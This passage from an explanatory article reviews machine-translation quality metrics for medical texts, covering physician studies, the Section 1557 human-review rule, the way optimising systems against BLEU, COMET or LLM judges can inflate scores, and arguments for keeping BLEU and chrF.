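Natural errors were harder to separate. On the biomedical ratings that Zouhar and colleagues collected, the overlap between answers averaged 0.74 for translations with only neutral remarks and 0.69 for those with a critical error. The best version had a Kendall's tau of 0.265 with the human scores. BLEU's tau of 0.213 on the same collection covered more language directions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

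Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject each translation, counting a rejection as correct if the translation had a major or critical error. AskQE was correct 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for back-translation scored by BERTScore, 63.8% for XCOMET-QE and 59.6% for MetricX-QE. Another rule in the same test, which rejected a translation only when more than five answers differed, was correct almost as often (74.2%). That rule must have accepted nearly every translation, because passages had an average of only 3.4 questions. Measuring accuracy also gives the same weight to accepting a dangerous translation as to rejecting a good one.

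### Physicians deciding what to hand over

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether such checks help doctors. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions into Chinese, deliberately including many that were likely to go wrong. Three bilingual physicians agreed on how risky each translation was, and found that nine posed a moderate or greater risk to a patient.

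Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient and said how confident they were. They first did this with no help, then 30 of them repeated the task with quality estimation and 35 with a back-translation. The quality estimation group saw one of three labels: the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it. These labels replaced COMET-QE's raw score, which is hard to interpret.

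The researchers combined correctness and confidence in one measure:

Confidence-weighted accuracy = average of (+confidence/5 if right, −confidence/5 if wrong)

A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100%. The quality estimation group's score improved from 11.2% to 19.6%, while the back-translation group's score stayed about the same, at 7.9% and 8.6%.

On the risky translations, the result was the opposite. This table shows the share of physicians who made the right decision about some of the sentences:

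| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Back-translation | Quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics and their doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting spell | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

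COMET-QE's labels explain part of the gap. It rated two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the source, and it labelled both high-risk ones as keeping most of the meaning. A physician who trusted the label would have given them to patients. Physicians with a back-translation could see that something was wrong. Quality estimation helped more with good translations, which physicians using back-translation were more inclined to hold back.

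The study covers one language pair, one translation program and an older version of COMET, and no participant saw both kinds of help together. The paper also quotes a BLEU score of 38.5 for Google Translate on a general English–Chinese test, but that score did not identify the nine risky translations. The physicians said they would prefer a yes-or-no answer, the location of each error and medical categories for the errors.

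### Human review under Section 1557

In the United States, the law does not leave this decision to a score. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a requirement about machine translation to its rules in 2024. The wording in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* covers three situations:

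- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

In any of these, a qualified human translator must review the machine translation. Discharge instructions and consent forms would nearly always qualify. Hospitals may still use machine translation, according to the legal commentary on Mondaq. HHS took a similar position under earlier Section 1557 rules. Slator quotes it as saying that automated translation was sufficient only if a qualified translator checked and edited it as needed.

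McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* adds that the review should take place "as soon as practicable" and that an employee's own claim to be fluent does not meet the translation requirements. According to the HHS letter, language services must also be accurate and timely, which is difficult when a patient leaves an emergency department at night and no translator is on duty.

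The machine translation requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 rules by then, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes those parts as concerning gender identity, not language. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effects on different groups, to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. That could make poor language services harder to challenge, but it is a different regulation from the one on machine translation.

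The rule sets no minimum score on BLEU or any other metric, so a hospital can't replace the reviewer with a score. It also doesn't specify how the reviewer should work. Human translators make serious errors too, as the professional translations in the Seattle study showed, so it is still worth checking doses, negations and drug names again after the review.

### Tuning a system to a metric

Developers also use metrics to build translation systems, which changes what the scores mean. In reranking, the system produces many drafts and keeps the one with the highest quality estimation score. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, it uses a metric to compare the drafts with each other and keeps the one most similar to the rest.

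Suppose a system writes 16 drafts of equal quality, and the metric's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 16 scores will be almost 9 points above the average. Reranking, which keeps the highest-scoring draft, therefore raises the system's score by that much without improving the translations. In practice the drafts differ in quality, so reranking usually brings some real improvement too, but the score from the metric that chose the drafts doesn't show how much of the gain is real.

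The WMT organisers warned about this bias in their automatic ranking for 2025 and combined several metrics to limit it. But they acknowledged that the scores of different learned metrics tend to rise and fall together, so combining them offers less protection. Some teams had also trained their systems on GEMBA-ESA, the judging method used in the ranking.

Training on an LLM judge also passes on the judge's weaknesses. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model that a team at Cohere trained in five stages, one of which rewarded translations that an LLM judge rated highly. That stage improved adequacy but made translations worse in a few less widely used languages, because the judge was weak in them. The team needed another round of training to repair the damage.

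The same paper shows how differently two metrics can rank systems. Cohere's model ranks first on GEMBA, and Google Translate ranks 14th of 16. On XCOMET-XL, with a different test set, Google scores 80.8 and Cohere's model scores 80.6 or 80.7, depending on the version. Cohere had used GEMBA to select training data, so its lead on GEMBA is weaker evidence than it would be for a system developed without GEMBA.

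BLEU is not immune when it becomes the target. Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, trained two small LLMs with a reward that gave equal weight to BLEU and to the use of required terms:

Reward = ½ × BLEU + ½ × share of required terms present

For each training sentence, the model generated 16 translations, and training made those with higher rewards more likely. The earlier hypoglycaemia example shows how this reward could go wrong. The dangerous translation, with "hyperglycaemia", has a BLEU of 0.70 and lacks the required term, so its reward is 0.35. Adding "hypoglycaemia" after the last word lowers BLEU to 0.65 but raises the reward to 0.82. The safe wording, "low blood sugar", would get only 0.29.

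These are the results for the Qwen3 model before and after this stage of training. CometKiwi played no part in the reward:

| Target language | Term accuracy, before → after | CometKiwi with glossary | CometKiwi without glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 55% → 71% | 0.776 → 0.706 | 0.790 → 0.776 |
| Spanish | 59% → 62% | 0.806 → 0.763 | 0.815 → 0.812 |
| Russian | 41% → 55% | 0.794 → 0.739 | 0.803 → 0.782 |

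The model used more of the required terms, but its CometKiwi scores fell, and they fell much further when it had a glossary to follow. This suggests the reward for terms did more harm than the reward for BLEU. The other model, Gemma 3, gained almost as many terms in German with hardly any loss on CometKiwi. No human rated the translations, so part of the fall could be due to CometKiwi giving low scores to unusual but correct terms.

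### The case for keeping BLEU

BLEU is most useful as a second check on systems that nobody has trained to score well on it. If a new version scores higher on COMET but no higher on BLEU, the translations may have become freer and better, or the training may have raised the COMET score without improving them, as probably happened with some systems in WMT's 2025 round. A person has to read a sample to find out which, but without the BLEU score the developer might not have known to check.

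BLEU also gives the same score every time it is run on the same texts with the same settings. An LLM judge may score the same translation differently from one run to the next, and the latest version of GEMBA-MQM averages ten runs to reduce this variation. The company behind a judge can also change or withdraw the model. Anyone who has the texts and settings behind a BLEU score from 2018 can reproduce it exactly today, on an ordinary computer and without sending patient records anywhere.

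A developer can work out why a BLEU score changed. Suppose an update lowers a system's score from 40 to 30. If the four precisions are unchanged and the brevity penalty has gone from 1 to 0.75, the translations are now about 22% shorter than the references. The system is leaving text out, so the developer knows to look for missing sentences. A fall in COMET from 0.86 to 0.82 can't be broken down in this way.

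BLEU needs no training on human ratings, so it can be used for languages and subjects in which nobody has rated any translations. But it needs good references, which can cost more than the ratings would. With a few hundred carefully checked references, a hospital that translates the same kinds of leaflet every year could compare each new version of its system with the last and notice a serious failure, such as output in the wrong language.

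Nearly all of this also applies to chrF, which takes as little computation and is as repeatable. In WMT's 2024 and 2025 tests, its scores matched human ratings slightly better than BLEU's did. An organisation with years of stored BLEU scores has good reason to keep calculating BLEU, but one starting now could choose chrF instead.
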